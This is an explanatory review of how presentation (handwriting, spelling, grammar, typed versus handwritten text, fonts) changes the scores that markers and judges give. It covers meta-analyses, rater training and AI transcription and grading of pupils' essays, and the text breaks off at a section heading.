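# How presentation sways expert judges in peer review, grading, grant panels and wine tasting

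## What a presentation effect is and how it is measured

The same school essay can get different marks depending on whether the handwriting is neat or poor. This is a presentation effect, a change in an evaluator's score that comes from how a work looks or how it is labeled while its content stays the same. Researchers have looked for presentation effects in school marking, peer review (where scientists judge one another's papers), grant panels and wine tasting, and more recently in preference labels, which record which of two AI answers a judge preferred.

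Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, use the term "presentation effect" for the effects of handwriting, spelling, grammar and typed text, and they trace the research back to a 1927 experiment by James. James tested whether a student could raise a paper's grade from a C to a B by copying it out more neatly. Teachers scored four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, when they had probably forgotten their first marks, they scored the same compositions with the good and poor handwriting swapped. Legibility made a difference of nine points.

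### Why a correlation is not enough

A simpler study would collect marked essays and check whether the neat ones have higher marks. They probably would, but a researcher would learn little about the teachers from this. Santangelo and Graham (2016), in *A Comprehensive Meta-analysis*, pooled experiments on handwriting lessons and found that the lessons also improved the quality and length of what pupils wrote. Neat handwriting and good content can therefore go together for reasons unrelated to the marker, so a teacher who ignored handwriting would still, on average, give neat essays higher marks.

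The correlation and the presentation effect can have opposite signs. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) cites earlier work in which students who used more long words in class assignments had higher scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Oppenheimer took excerpts from graduate school application essays, replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus, and gave each of 71 Stanford students one version to judge. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the original excerpts averaged 0.67 and the reworded ones −2.1.

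That result is shaky for two reasons. The test statistic (F = 2.46) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, although the paper reports it as below 0.05. Mechanical substitution can also spoil the sense of a sentence as well as lengthen it. Oppenheimer addressed the second problem by reversing the procedure. He had 85 students read a wordy sociology abstract, either as written or with its long words replaced by shorter ones, and they rated the author's intelligence at 4.26 out of 7 for the original and 4.80 for the simplified text. The evidence is still modest, but it shows how long words could be a sign of an able student and still lower readers' opinion of that student.

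### Matched-version experiments

A matched-version experiment solves the correlation problem by having different judges score versions of one work that differ only in presentation. No judge sees both versions, so none can remember an earlier mark or guess the study's purpose by comparing them. The drawback is that one group of judges may be stricter than the other.

Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, dealt with this by swapping the handwriting between groups from essay to essay. Suppose group A reads essay 1 in neat writing and essay 2 in poor writing, while group B gets the reverse. Let a and b be the leniency of the two groups, q1 and q2 the quality of the essays, and e the lift from neat writing. Then:

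- On essay 1, A's average minus B's is (q1 + a + e) − (q1 + b) = e + (a − b).
- On essay 2, B's average minus A's is (q2 + b + e) − (q2 + a) = e + (b − a).

The mean of these two differences is e, because leniency and essay quality both cancel out. Greifeneder and colleagues used this design with 132 German students across a pre-test and two experiments, and again found that the more legible copies received higher evaluations.

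The comparison is valid only if the versions have the same content. This is easy to ensure when testing handwriting, because someone can copy out the same text twice. It is much harder when testing prose style, because changing the wording nearly always changes the meaning slightly, as it did with Oppenheimer's thesaurus substitutions.

### Effect sizes and what they do to decisions

James's nine-point difference is hard to compare with a half-point difference on a seven-point scale. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the two average scores by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread, to get an effect size. If neat copies average 72, poor copies average 70 and the SD is 10, the effect size is 0.2 SD.

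To see what 0.2 SD does to a decision, suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the top 25% of submissions pass. The bar then stands 0.67 SD above the mean. A submission about which nothing else is known has a 25% chance of clearing it. Give that one submission a lift of 0.2 SD and leave everyone else alone, and it needs to be only 0.47 SD above the mean on its other merits, which happens about 32% of the time. The same arithmetic for other bars and a larger lift gives:

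| Share that passes | Chance with a lift of 0.2 SD | Chance with a lift of 0.5 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 69% |
| 25% | 32% | 43% |
| 10% | 14% | 22% |

A given lift raises the chance of passing by a larger proportion when selection is stricter. At a 10% pass rate, a lift of 0.2 SD raises a submission's chance by about two fifths, to about 14%. If every submission gets the same lift, no decision changes, because the passing score rises by the same amount.

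Effect sizes are easy to misread because the SD can measure different things. Graham and colleagues note that many handwriting experiments had a large number of markers score different versions of a single composition, whereas experiments on typed text had a few markers score many compositions. The SD in those handwriting experiments reflects how much markers disagree about one essay, while the SD in the typing experiments also reflects how much the essays differ. If markers' scores for one essay have an SD of 5 points and scores across a whole class have an SD of 10, a two-point increase is 0.4 SD on the first measure and 0.2 SD on the second. The table above requires the SD among competing submissions.

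### Processing fluency

The usual psychological explanation starts from processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read or perceive. Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, describe how it could raise a mark. Legible handwriting is easy to read, and the marker experiences that ease as mildly pleasant or as a sign that things are going well. The marker has this feeling while judging the essay and mistakes it for a response to the essay's quality or the writer's ability. On this account, handwriting can affect the mark even if the marker has no opinion about handwriting.

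Oppenheimer tested the idea by having 51 students read the same application essay, half of them in Times New Roman and half in a hard-to-read italic display font. The instructions and rating scales were in the same font as the essay, so that readers would attribute the font to the experimenter rather than the applicant. They rated the applicant's intelligence at 4.50 out of 7 in the easy font and 4.04 in the hard one. The difference of 0.48 SD was significant only in a one-tailed test, which tests only for an effect in the predicted direction.

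If presentation sways readers because they attribute a feeling to the wrong cause, readers who notice the true cause should stop counting that feeling, a response psychologists call discounting. In a further experiment, Oppenheimer printed some of the questionnaires when the department's printer was low on toner, so the text was faint and streaky and the cause was obvious. Of the 27 readers, those with faint copies rated the author at 5.0, against 4.0 for those with clean copies, and were more willing to admit the applicant. They seem to have overcorrected for the bad printing. With so few readers, the size of the reversal is very uncertain, but its direction matters for any attempt to warn judges. Reber and Greifeneder also caution that people find it hard to know how much to correct.

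Fluency is one of several possible explanations. A marker might guess from the handwriting that the writer is a girl and mark accordingly, but Greifeneder and colleagues found that guesses about gender did not account for their result. Sheppard suggested in 1929 that a marker faced with a messy paper may give up halfway, or glance at it and award what the student seems to deserve. The marker would then miss part of the content, which could explain the low score without any misplaced feeling.

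### Limits of the fluency account

Ease of reading affects some judgments more than others. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) showed people trivia statements in high or low visual contrast, some of which paraphrased statements they had encountered earlier. Repeated content did more to make statements seem true, while high contrast did more to make them look attractive. Other research on truth fits this pattern. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which covers 182 studies, estimates the effect of repetition at 0.37 SD after correcting for unpublished null results, while *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the findings on visual contrast as mixed. Grading content is closer to judging truth than beauty, so the effect of easy-to-read handwriting may be too weak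 on its own to explain a large difference in grades.

A second branch of fluency theory, which has weaker support, holds that difficult reading prompts people to think more carefully. If that were true, printing submissions in a hard-to-read font might lead to better judgments. In the best-known study, which had 40 participants, people solved more problems on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, when the font was hard to read. The Learning Scientists (2016), a group of psychologists who write about research on learning, report that in pooled data from more than 7,000 people, the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* lists several failed replications of the related claim that hard-to-read fonts help people remember what they read.

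Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) tested the same idea on framing in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*. Framing is the tendency to prefer a safe option when its outcome is described as lives saved and a gamble when the same outcome is described as deaths. Two experiments, with 158 and 271 participants, found that a hard-to-read font did not reliably reduce the effect. A third, with 732 participants and a plan registered in advance, found a small reduction. The wording shifted choices by 32 percentage points in the easy font and by 20 in the hard font (p = 0.044, one-sided). When Korn and colleagues pooled all three experiments, the reduction disappeared.

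Korn and colleagues suspect that a warning was responsible. Only the second experiment's instructions told people that the font might be hard to read, and in that experiment the hard font went with a larger framing effect on the main scenario. If they are right, this is another case of discounting, though they found the pattern only after the fact. The claim that a reader can mistake ease for quality is separate from the one about careful thinking, and none of this refutes it. But there is reason to be cautious about Oppenheimer's font and toner results, since they rest on samples of about the same size as the 40 people whose result vanished.

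### When presentation should count

A matched-version experiment can show that presentation affects scores. Whether it should affect them depends on what the judge is supposed to be judging, and it helps to distinguish three situations.

When a feature is irrelevant to the criterion, any effect it has on the mark is an error. Handwriting in a history exam is an example, provided the marker can read it. But some features are part of the criterion, like spelling in a writing test, and a marker should take them into account. If nobody tells judges which features are relevant, they decide for themselves. Klein and Taub (2005), in *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation of student essays*, gave 53 teachers compositions that varied in legibility, writing tool and decoration such as underlining. The teachers let the features they considered pertinent and fair affect the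 grade and overlooked the ones they considered irrelevant.

A presentation effect is hardest to interpret when the cue is informative, meaning that the feature of presentation is not part of the criterion but does predict the quality being judged. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* examined 299 replications of published studies and found that the wording of the original paper helped predict whether its result would hold up, even after allowing for the study's design, results and authors. A reviewer who has a few hours for a paper and cannot rerun the experiment could reasonably give such a cue some weight. That reviewer would show a presentation effect in a matched-version experiment while making fewer mistakes on real papers, but would underrate sound work written in the wrong sort of prose. Cues also become less informative once writers learn about them. In a poll of 110 Stanford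 undergraduates, Oppenheimer found that 86.4% had at some point used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

### Families of remedy

Blinding hides a feature, such as an author's name or a wine's label, from the judge. Standardising gives every work the same presentation, for example by typing all essays before marking, which Graham and colleagues consider effective but expensive. Rater training teaches judges about a particular presentation effect and has them practise scoring with it in mind. Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, built such training around the causes of the score gap between handwritten and typed answers. Statistical adjustment estimates the effect of a feature after judging and removes it from the scores. If the estimate is based only on a correlation, the adjustment also removes real differences in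 quality.

Averaging scores across judges improves reliability, which is how closely scores agree when the same work is judged again, by the same judge or another. The average of nine independent judges' scores has a third of the random error of a single judge's score. But if all nine judges give two extra points for neat handwriting, the average is also two points higher.

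## Handwriting and spelling in essay grading

James concluded from the nine-point gap between neat and messy copies of the same compositions that handwriting had too much influence on grades. The 1927 design holds up well. Two compositions went from neat to messy and two from messy to neat, so if teachers had become stricter between the two rounds of scoring, scores for neat and messy copies would have fallen equally. But the study used only four compositions, all of average quality, so it cannot show whether the gap would appear with other essays and other handwriting.

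In a 1970 experiment, a researcher chose ten essays by 11-year-olds on "The day of the big fog" and ten other children with contrasting handwriting. Each of these children copied out all ten essays, producing 100 scripts. Fifty teachers, in groups of five, ranked the scripts on overall impression without being told that the experiment was about handwriting. Each group came from a different school, half of them primary and half secondary. If each group ranked ten scripts, the ten groups would cover all 100 exactly once.

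Handwriting significantly influenced the marks (p = 0.001), and there was some sign that primary and secondary teachers differed in their attitude to it. The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Ranking may also have exaggerated the effect, since a teacher who has to separate two equally good essays might do so by their handwriting.

### The pooled experiments

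The best source for the size of these effects is still the meta-analysis by Graham and colleagues. They accepted experiments in English that tested how handwriting, spelling, grammar or typed text affected the scores given to work by students from first grade to college, and that had enough statistics to calculate an effect size. With one exception, the experiments on handwriting, spelling and grammar also had to use different versions of the same text. The scorers were teachers, trainee teachers, graduate assistants or college instructors. Seventeen papers qualified out of nearly 7,000 search results. They don't include James's experiment or the one from 1970, so the pooled figures are separate evidence.

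| Feature | Experiments | Effect size (SD) | 95% interval | Where a median paper would land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, all students | 9 | −0.76 | −1.05 to −0.50 | 22nd percentile |
| Poor handwriting, school pupils | 5 | −1.03 | −1.29 to −0.76 | 15th percentile |
| Poor handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 | −0.75 to −0.04 | 35th percentile |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | −0.56 to −0.20 | 35th percentile |
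| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.36 | 29th percentile |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, in which about 15% of scores lie more than 1.03 SD below the mean. A school pupil's paper that would have been at the 50th percentile therefore falls to about the 15th. Using the ends of the interval, Graham and colleagues estimate that it falls to between the 10th and 22nd percentiles.

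The drop to the 15th percentile probably overstates how far a paper would fall in a real class. In most of the handwriting experiments, the SD measures how much markers disagree about the same essay, so the 15th percentile is a position among the marks that different teachers would give to one neat essay. If the differences between essays in a real class made the SD twice as large, the same loss of marks would be about 0.5 SD, and the paper would fall from the middle of the class to roughly the 30th percentile.

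The handwriting figures also compare only good handwriting with poor, leaving out ordinary handwriting. In two experiments that Sheppard published in 1929, for instance, the neat version rated 90 on a 100-point scale of handwriting quality and the messy version 30. Such a comparison cannot separate a penalty for messiness from a reward for neatness. But the poor versions were readable and far from the worst that pupils produce, so some pupils may lose more than these figures suggest.

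### How firm the numbers are

The estimate for school pupils depends heavily on two experiments by Sheppard, which used the same pair of versions of a writing sample and found effects of −1.10 and −1.30 SD. Each had 225 scorers, so together they account for 450 of the 605 scorers in the five school experiments. Graham and colleagues class only one of the nine handwriting experiments as a true experiment, meaning one that assigned scorers to versions at random. That experiment, a 1969 study by Marshall and Powers with 70 trainee teachers, found an effect of −0.38 SD, the smallest of the five for school pupils.

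Graham and colleagues address the worry about design by comparing all the experiments in the review, including those on typed text. True experiments averaged −0.44 SD and the rest −0.49 SD, so the weaker designs do not seem to have inflated the results in general. They also suspect that some of the studies they classed as weaker assigned scorers at random without reporting it. But this does little to settle the question for handwriting, because the only true experiment on it found an effect far smaller than the average. That one study of 70 people cannot overturn the others, but it would not be surprising if a modern randomised experiment found an effect well below 1 SD.

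The nine handwriting effects also vary widely, and about 81% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The difference between school pupils and college students explains part of this. College students lose less for poor handwriting, and the gap is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the school results still vary by more than chance would produce. Nobody knows why the two groups differ. Markers may expect adults to write untidily, or the difference may come from Sheppard's experiments, which all fall in one of the two groups.

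None of the handwriting experiments trained the scorers, although just over half used experienced teachers. The results therefore apply more to a teacher marking homework than to an exam board with a detailed marking scheme. But training may not help much. Graham and colleagues note that ordinary scoring training did not remove presentation effects in any of the studies that provided it, though most of those studies concerned typed text. Null results may also be missing, since 16 of the 17 papers were published.

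The evidence on spelling and grammar is firmer than the evidence on handwriting, though the effects are smaller. Three of the five spelling studies and four of the five grammar studies were true experiments, and the results within each group vary little more than they would by chance. In most of the studies, scorers were supposed to judge the quality of the content, so they should have ignored the errors. Marshall and Powers tested all three features in one experiment and found effects of −1.00 SD for grammar, −0.38 for handwriting and −0.32 for spelling. Handwriting has the largest effect in the pooled figures, but that may be because different studies tested different features.

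It is also unclear how many spelling errors a writer can make before the mark drops. Misspelling 3% of the words lowered marks by 0.59 SD in one experiment, while misspelling 13% did not lower them in another. The second experiment used a college essay and different scorers, so the comparison does not show that more errors do less harm. No experiment in the review tested an essay with only 1% or 2% of its words misspelled, although many real essays would fall in that range.

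### Why markers respond to handwriting

In *On writing legibly* (2010), Greifeneder, Alt and colleagues reported three experiments in which people rated essays higher when the handwriting was more legible. They attributed the effect to processing fluency, or ease of reading. In 2012, Greifeneder and colleagues used several essays of varying quality and found that legibility affected opinions of the writer's ability as well as of the content. The judges in the 2012 experiments were university students, so the results are better evidence of how readers in general respond than of how large the effect is among teachers.

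Markers do guess the writer's gender. No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments, quotes experienced examiners whom Ofqual, England's exam regulator, studied in 2018. One decided of a script that "this is definitely a boy", and another complained of "scruffy writing". Guesses about gender did not explain the legibility effect in the 2012 experiments, but gender might still change the size of the penalty. In *Grading up*, Mitchell and Leskovansky (2020) had people grade neat and messy essays under male, female or ambiguous names, and found that the effect of perceived handwriting on grades depended on the writer's perceived gender.

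In the 2010 experiments, grading was also less biased by legibility when graders were warned that ease of reading might be influencing them, according to Reber and Greifeneder. People failed to correct their judgments in some experiments on other tasks, including one in which they predicted how well they would remember words in large and small type. Reber and Greifeneder suggest this may be because asking people to ignore a feature is not enough, and they may need to be told how it could bias them. If that is right, telling graders that "messy writing is tiring to read, and this may lower your opinion of the essay" should work better than telling them to "ignore the handwriting".

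A warning like this assumes that markers penalize handwriting unintentionally, but some probably do it on purpose. Klein and Taub used four papers by sixth-graders that impartial experts had already graded at 80%. A student with poor handwriting copied two of them, and a student with good handwriting copied the other two. The messy papers scored 1.10 SD lower. The neat and messy papers were different essays, so small differences in content could have contributed to the gap. This is the study for which Graham and colleagues made an exception to their rules.

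If Klein and Taub were right that teachers ignore features they consider irrelevant, these teachers must have thought it fair to mark pupils down for poor legibility. A teacher who believes pupils should write legibly will not change the mark after learning about fluency. A marking scheme that excludes handwriting, or gives it a fixed number of points, would deal with this more directly.

The penalty may also depend on the marker's own handwriting. In *Essay Grades* (1972), Huck and Bounds found that graders with neat handwriting gave messy essays lower marks than neat ones, while neatness had no apparent effect on graders whose own handwriting was messy. Familiarity might explain this, since people with messy handwriting have spent years reading their own, and Mangas Afonso, Keizer and colleagues (2024) cite research in which readers preferred typefaces they were used to. Sympathy might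 explain it equally well. But the study had only 34 graders, so finding no effect among those with messy handwriting is weak evidence that there was none. Graham and colleagues call for a replication.

Markers' expectations of a student also affect the marks they give. In a 1979 experiment by Chase, according to a research report from ACT, the American testing organization, graders had information about the past achievement of hypothetical students. Those with high expectations gave higher marks than those with low expectations, especially when the handwriting was poor. When markers struggle to read an essay, they seem to fill the gaps with what they expect the student to have written. The meta-analysis reports almost no overall effect of handwriting in this experiment (+0.07 SD), but that average could combine a loss for students with a bad reputation and a gain for those with a good one.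 Hiding the student's name would prevent reputation from affecting the mark, even if the handwriting stayed visible.

Handwriting may be an informative cue to how well a child writes. Roessingh, Nordstokke and Colp (2019), in *Beyond Presentation Effects*, studied writing by fourth-graders and found a relationship between the quality of their handwriting and the number of words they produced. This would be a good reason to use handwriting if a marker had to guess a child's ability at a glance, but a marker who has the whole essay can judge the writing directly. Counting the handwriting as well risks marking down children who write well but have poor handwriting.

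### Many judgments per script

No More Marking uses comparative judgment, in which a teacher reads two scripts and picks the better one. A statistical model turns thousands of these choices into a scale. Each script gets 20 views, whereas in traditional marking usually only one person reads it. The company argues that different teachers' errors and biases will therefore cancel out.

But comparisons have the same limit as averaged scores: they cannot remove a preference that teachers share. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model for such data, gives each script a position s on the scale and sets the probability that a judge prefers script A to script B at

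P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB)).

Suppose two essays are equally good, but teachers choose the messy one only 40% of the time. The model will place it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 units, below the neat one. More judgments will bring the estimate closer to 0.41, not to zero. If Huck and Bounds were right that teachers with messy handwriting do not mind messy essays, including them among the judges would shrink the gap, but closing it would require some teachers who preferred messy essays.

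Repeated judging protects pupils from the bad luck of having a single marker who cares a lot about handwriting. When each script is judged 20 times, everyone with poor handwriting faces roughly the average penalty. But No More Marking itself says it cannot claim to eliminate handwriting bias this way.

### AI transcription and AI judges

AI transcription largely removes the expense of typing out every essay. At No More Marking, an AI judge now compares the transcribed essays, and the company recommends that the AI make 90% of the decisions and teachers 10%. Teachers can also switch between the pupil's handwriting and the typed transcription while they judge.

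The company describes its AI judging as "largely immune to handwriting bias". The Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* goes further and tells schools that transcription eliminates the problem. The published results measure something else, namely how often the AI and the teachers agree:

- In the first large trial, as reported in Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment*, 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12 from 44 schools took part. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. Teachers had agreed with one another 87% of the time in the previous comparable assessment.
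- The company gives figures for a much bigger assessment, with about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 schools, in No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*. The AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 human decisions. Most disagreements were over scripts of similar quality, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700.

Neither agreement rate shows how much handwriting affected the teachers. In the first trial, teachers agreed with one another more often than with the AI. This could be because they share a dislike of messy scripts that the AI lacks, or because handwriting had no effect and the AI was a slightly worse judge.

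The direct evidence about handwriting comes from No More Marking's review of the largest disagreements. In the biggest one, the teacher had rejected a script that was hard to read, and the company considers the transcription proof that the writing was good. In the earlier trial, some teachers accepted on review that handwriting had biased them, while others had clicked the wrong button. These cases show that handwriting sometimes causes serious mistakes, but they were the most extreme among thousands of decisions, so they are weak evidence of the average penalty for poor handwriting. The company was also reviewing its own product.

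No More Marking could easily run a better test with its existing tools. It could show some teachers only the handwritten scripts and others only the transcriptions, rate the legibility of each script separately, and check whether messy scripts gain more from transcription than neat ones. The company announced a trial of the switching feature for its summer assessments, but the agreement figures above do not come from such a comparison.

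Transcription also has to be equally accurate for neat and messy writers. If the software misreads more words in messy scripts, those pupils will still lose marks because of the transcription errors. Recent studies differ on how serious this problem is. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports near-zero grading error on fully correct handwritten solutions and concludes that reading handwriting no longer limits models that work directly from images. However, a fully correct solution is easy to grade even if the model misreads a symbol or two. *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes work on mathematics exams whose researchers stressed that results were sensitive to transcription and needed human checks. According to *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of university exams,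 handwritten answers are still harder than typed ones for any language model.

Even a perfect transcription keeps the pupil's spelling and grammar mistakes. That is right for a test of writing, but in a history exam it leaves two of the three presentation effects in place, and an AI judge may respond to them as strongly as a teacher would. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026) added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to 180 student answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, without changing whether the content was correct. On the essays, two AI models gave significantly lower scores for all three changes, with effect sizes from 0.64 to 4.25 SD, even though the prompt told them to disregard style. The largest effect may partly reflect a small SD, if the models gave nearly the same score to every unaltered essay. The University of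 Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* likewise found AI marks too sensitive to essay length and range of vocabulary, although it examined marks for university work, not comparisons between pupils' scripts.

Letting teachers switch between the handwritten script and a typed transcription keeps a person in charge and allows them to catch transcription errors. But a teacher who sees the handwriting first may form an opinion before reading the typed text. Switching could also introduce a new unfairness, because markers tend to give typed copies lower scores than handwritten copies of the same essay. If teachers use the transcription mainly when a script is hard to read, pupils with the worst handwriting could be the ones who receive these lower scores.

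## Typed and handwritten copies of the same essay

If neat handwriting earns higher marks than messy handwriting, typed text should do better still. Researchers at ETS, an American testing company, expected this when the company was about to offer the Praxis, an exam for new teachers, on computer as well as on paper. They found the opposite. Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992), in *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process*, took essays from 32 students, each of whom had written one by hand and one on a word processor. They copied every essay into the other format, mixed the versions together and had readers score them. The handwritten versions scored higher on average, whichever way the student had originally written. (The journal version of 1994 lists Donald Powers first, so later papers call it Powers and colleagues.)

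An unpublished 1990 study at a community college had already found a penalty for typing. Its 300 handwritten essays scored 0.3 points lower on a six-point scale when someone typed them out, according to *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993). Processing fluency cannot explain these results, because it predicts higher marks for text that is easier to read.

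### The size of the penalty

Graham and colleagues pooled seven comparisons from five papers and estimated that typing lowers an essay's score by 0.48 SD (95% interval 0.32 to 0.64). Typed copies scored lower in all seven. The SD here is mostly the spread of scores among different essays, so this estimate is a better guide to a real exam than the handwriting figures are. An effect of this size would cut a single typed script's chance of placing in the top quarter among handwritten ones from 25% to about 12%.

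The pooled figure may overstate the effect, though. Four of the seven comparisons come from two researchers, Russell and Tao, and range from −0.47 to −0.83 SD. The only two that Graham and colleagues class as true experiments had effects of −0.24 and −0.27 SD.

The −0.27 comes from Wolfe and colleagues, and it probably isn't a penalty for typing at all. They had 80 handwritten and 77 word-processed essays by tenth-graders, and they too copied each into the other format. The handwritten essays dropped from 3.50 to 3.27 when typed, which is the comparison in the meta-analysis. But the word-processed essays also dropped, from 4.10 to 3.83, when copied out by hand. Let h be the benefit of being handwritten and c the cost of being a copy:

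- Handwritten originals minus their typed copies: h + c = 0.23.
- Typed originals minus their handwritten copies: c − h = 0.27.

Readers penalized copies (c = 0.25), but the format made almost no difference (h = −0.02). The copyists had added about two errors to each paper, and the copies also looked shorter than the originals.

In the ETS study, the handwritten version scored higher whether it was the original or the copy, so copying does not explain the result. Russell and Tao only turned handwriting into type, so copying could have lowered the scores of their typed versions. But when they checked ten transcripts, they found only three errors in 3,524 words, and two of those corrected a student's misspelling.

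### The reasons raters gave

Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, gave teachers 172 essays from grades 4, 8 and 10 of a school district near Boston. Each essay was presented in handwriting, in single-spaced type and in larger, double-spaced type. On a scale from 4 to 20, the single-spaced versions scored lower than the handwritten ones by an average of 2.0 points in grade 4, 2.2 in grade 8 (13.9 against 16.1) and 1.4 in grade 10.

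The double-spaced version tested a suggestion from the ETS study that typed essays lose marks because they look shorter and so seem to have taken less effort. Double spacing barely changed scores in grades 4 and 8. In grade 10, scores were lower than with single spacing, but the difference was not significant.

Afterwards the raters all said that the typed essays were easier to score because they were easier to read. None of them thought they had applied a different standard to the two formats. Only when Russell and Tao told them about the effect did they offer reasons for it:

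- All but four had noticed many more mechanical errors in the typed essays.
- Five had needed to keep reminding themselves that the typed essays were not final drafts. Nearly all the teachers said their own students drafted on paper and typed only the finished version.
- Four felt a stronger connection to the writer when they could see the handwriting. One took crossings-out as a sign that the student had "really tried hard".

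These reasons needed a separate test because people who have just learned they were biased may be guessing at the cause. Russell and Tao tested the first by asking two readers to read 30 of the eighth-grade essays once and mark every error they saw. Each reader saw half the essays in handwriting and half in type. They marked 8.23 spelling errors per essay in type and 4.69 in handwriting, although the errors were the same. They also found more passages confusing in type (1.06 against 0.25). Errors seem to be harder to notice in handwriting, and readers who have to decipher a sentence may give the writer the benefit of the doubt about its meaning.

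### Four versions of sixty essays

In their second paper of 2004, Russell and Tao tried to separate the causes. They prepared each of 60 other eighth-grade essays in four formats: the original handwriting, 12-point Times New Roman, a 14-point script font that imitates cursive, and Times New Roman with the spelling corrected. Eight raters worked in four pairs, and each pair scored all 60 essays once, 15 in each format.

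The raters scored topic development (ideas, organization and detail) and English conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation), and the two raters' scores were added together.

| Format | Topic development (max. 12) | Conventions (max. 8) | Total (max. 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.85 | 6.45 | 15.30 |
| Typed | 8.03 | 5.98 | 14.02 |
| Script font | 9.10 | 6.65 | 15.75 |
| Typed, spelling corrected | 8.37 | 6.47 | 14.83 |

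Typed copies scored 1.28 points (0.47 SD) lower than handwritten copies of the same essays. Most of the difference (0.82 points) was in topic development, where raters are not supposed to count mechanical errors. If type only made errors easier to see, and raters followed the scoring guide, the difference should have been mainly in conventions. Either the errors also lowered the raters' opinion of the ideas, or something else about type did.

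Correcting the spelling recovered 0.82 of the 1.28 points. Russell and Tao treat this as a small effect that might be chance (p = 0.20), but their test seems to overstate the uncertainty. Its standard error of 0.47 is what two unrelated sets of 60 essays would give, but every format contains the same essays. The overall F-test in the same paper implies a standard error of about 0.28, which makes the gain almost three standard errors, so spelling probably did affect the scores.

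It is harder to say how much of the penalty comes from the visibility of spelling errors, because the corrected typed essays lack errors that the handwritten copies still contain. If visibility were the whole explanation, the corrected essays should have scored at least as high as the handwritten ones. They matched them on conventions but scored 0.48 points lower on topic development, about 2.6 standard errors by the same calculation. The higher expectations that raters described, or other errors such as missing capitals, may also have contributed. A fifth format, handwriting with the spelling corrected, would have helped to isolate the effect of visibility.

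Essays in the script font had the highest average score, 1.73 points above those in ordinary type, with all of the student's errors left in. This suggests that raters are harsher on text that looks like print. The script's larger letters also made the essays look longer, but this is unlikely to explain the higher scores, since 14-point double-spaced type had not raised scores in the earlier study. Raters also could not have been responding to signs of a student's effort, such as crossings-out, because a font has none.

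But the font was hard to read. Four of the eight raters complained about it, and one apologized on the score sheet for only being able to "scan for predictable features". Two others said they had tended to score on a general impression. Raters may therefore have read the essays with the highest marks least carefully, which is why Russell and Tao advise against using the font as a remedy. The high marks for a hard-to-read font are also a second problem for the simple version of the fluency account.

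### Training raters to expect the effect

All the raters in this study had three hours of standard training with the state's scoring guide and sample essays. The eight in the first experiment still marked typed essays down, as trained raters did throughout the meta-analysis. In Massachusetts, the training might have contributed to the penalty, because the sample essays for each score were all handwritten. One rater said that seeing samples in both formats would have helped, since she had found herself applying different standards to typed and handwritten essays.

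Russell and Tao gave four further raters the standard training plus a supplement with five parts:

1. The raters reviewed earlier research on the effect.
2. They compared handwritten and typed versions of the same responses, looking at how long each version seemed and how visible its errors were.
3. They scored four responses in both formats and discussed why their scores differed.
4. The trainers suggested keeping a mental count of mechanical errors while reading.
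5. The trainers encouraged them to think about what was influencing them before they settled on a score.

These raters then scored the same 60 essays. Each pair read half in handwriting and half in type, with the formats swapped for the other pair. The handwritten essays averaged 15.07 and the typed ones 15.22. Training had raised the typed scores by 1.2 points and left the handwritten scores nearly unchanged, which would help an exam board compare new results with those from earlier years, when essays were handwritten.

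Russell and Tao conclude that training eliminated the effect, but it would be fairer to say that training reduced it, perhaps to nothing. With 60 essays, the data are compatible with a remaining penalty of half a point or a little more. Only four raters were trained, and the paper does not describe assigning them at random, so they might have been less bothered by type to begin with. They also knew what the study was about, and a rater who simply added a point to every typed essay would produce the same averages as one who had learned to read typed essays fairly.

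Training may also have made scoring less reliable. The two trained raters of a handwritten essay gave it the same total 27% of the time, compared with 47% for untrained raters. But trained raters' totals were within one point more often (84% compared with 77%), so they had more small disagreements and fewer large ones. On typed essays, exact agreement hardly changed (30% compared with 33%).

The other attempt at training was much less successful. After their first result, Farnum and colleagues changed the training and repeated the experiment with new readers. According to Wolfe and colleagues, trainers now explained that the two formats make different impressions, used essays in both, and watched for differences in standards. The typed essays were also double-spaced this time, but the gap shrank by only about 25%. Farnum and colleagues thought the remaining gap was too small to affect many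 certification decisions, but still recommended monitoring it during live scoring.

The two programs have much in common, so it is unclear why one removed a quarter of the gap and the other apparently removed all of it. Having raters count errors may help, because they would then miss fewer in the handwritten essays. With groups this small, chance is just as plausible an explanation. Russell and Tao called for a replication with more raters and essays.

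### Whether the penalty persists

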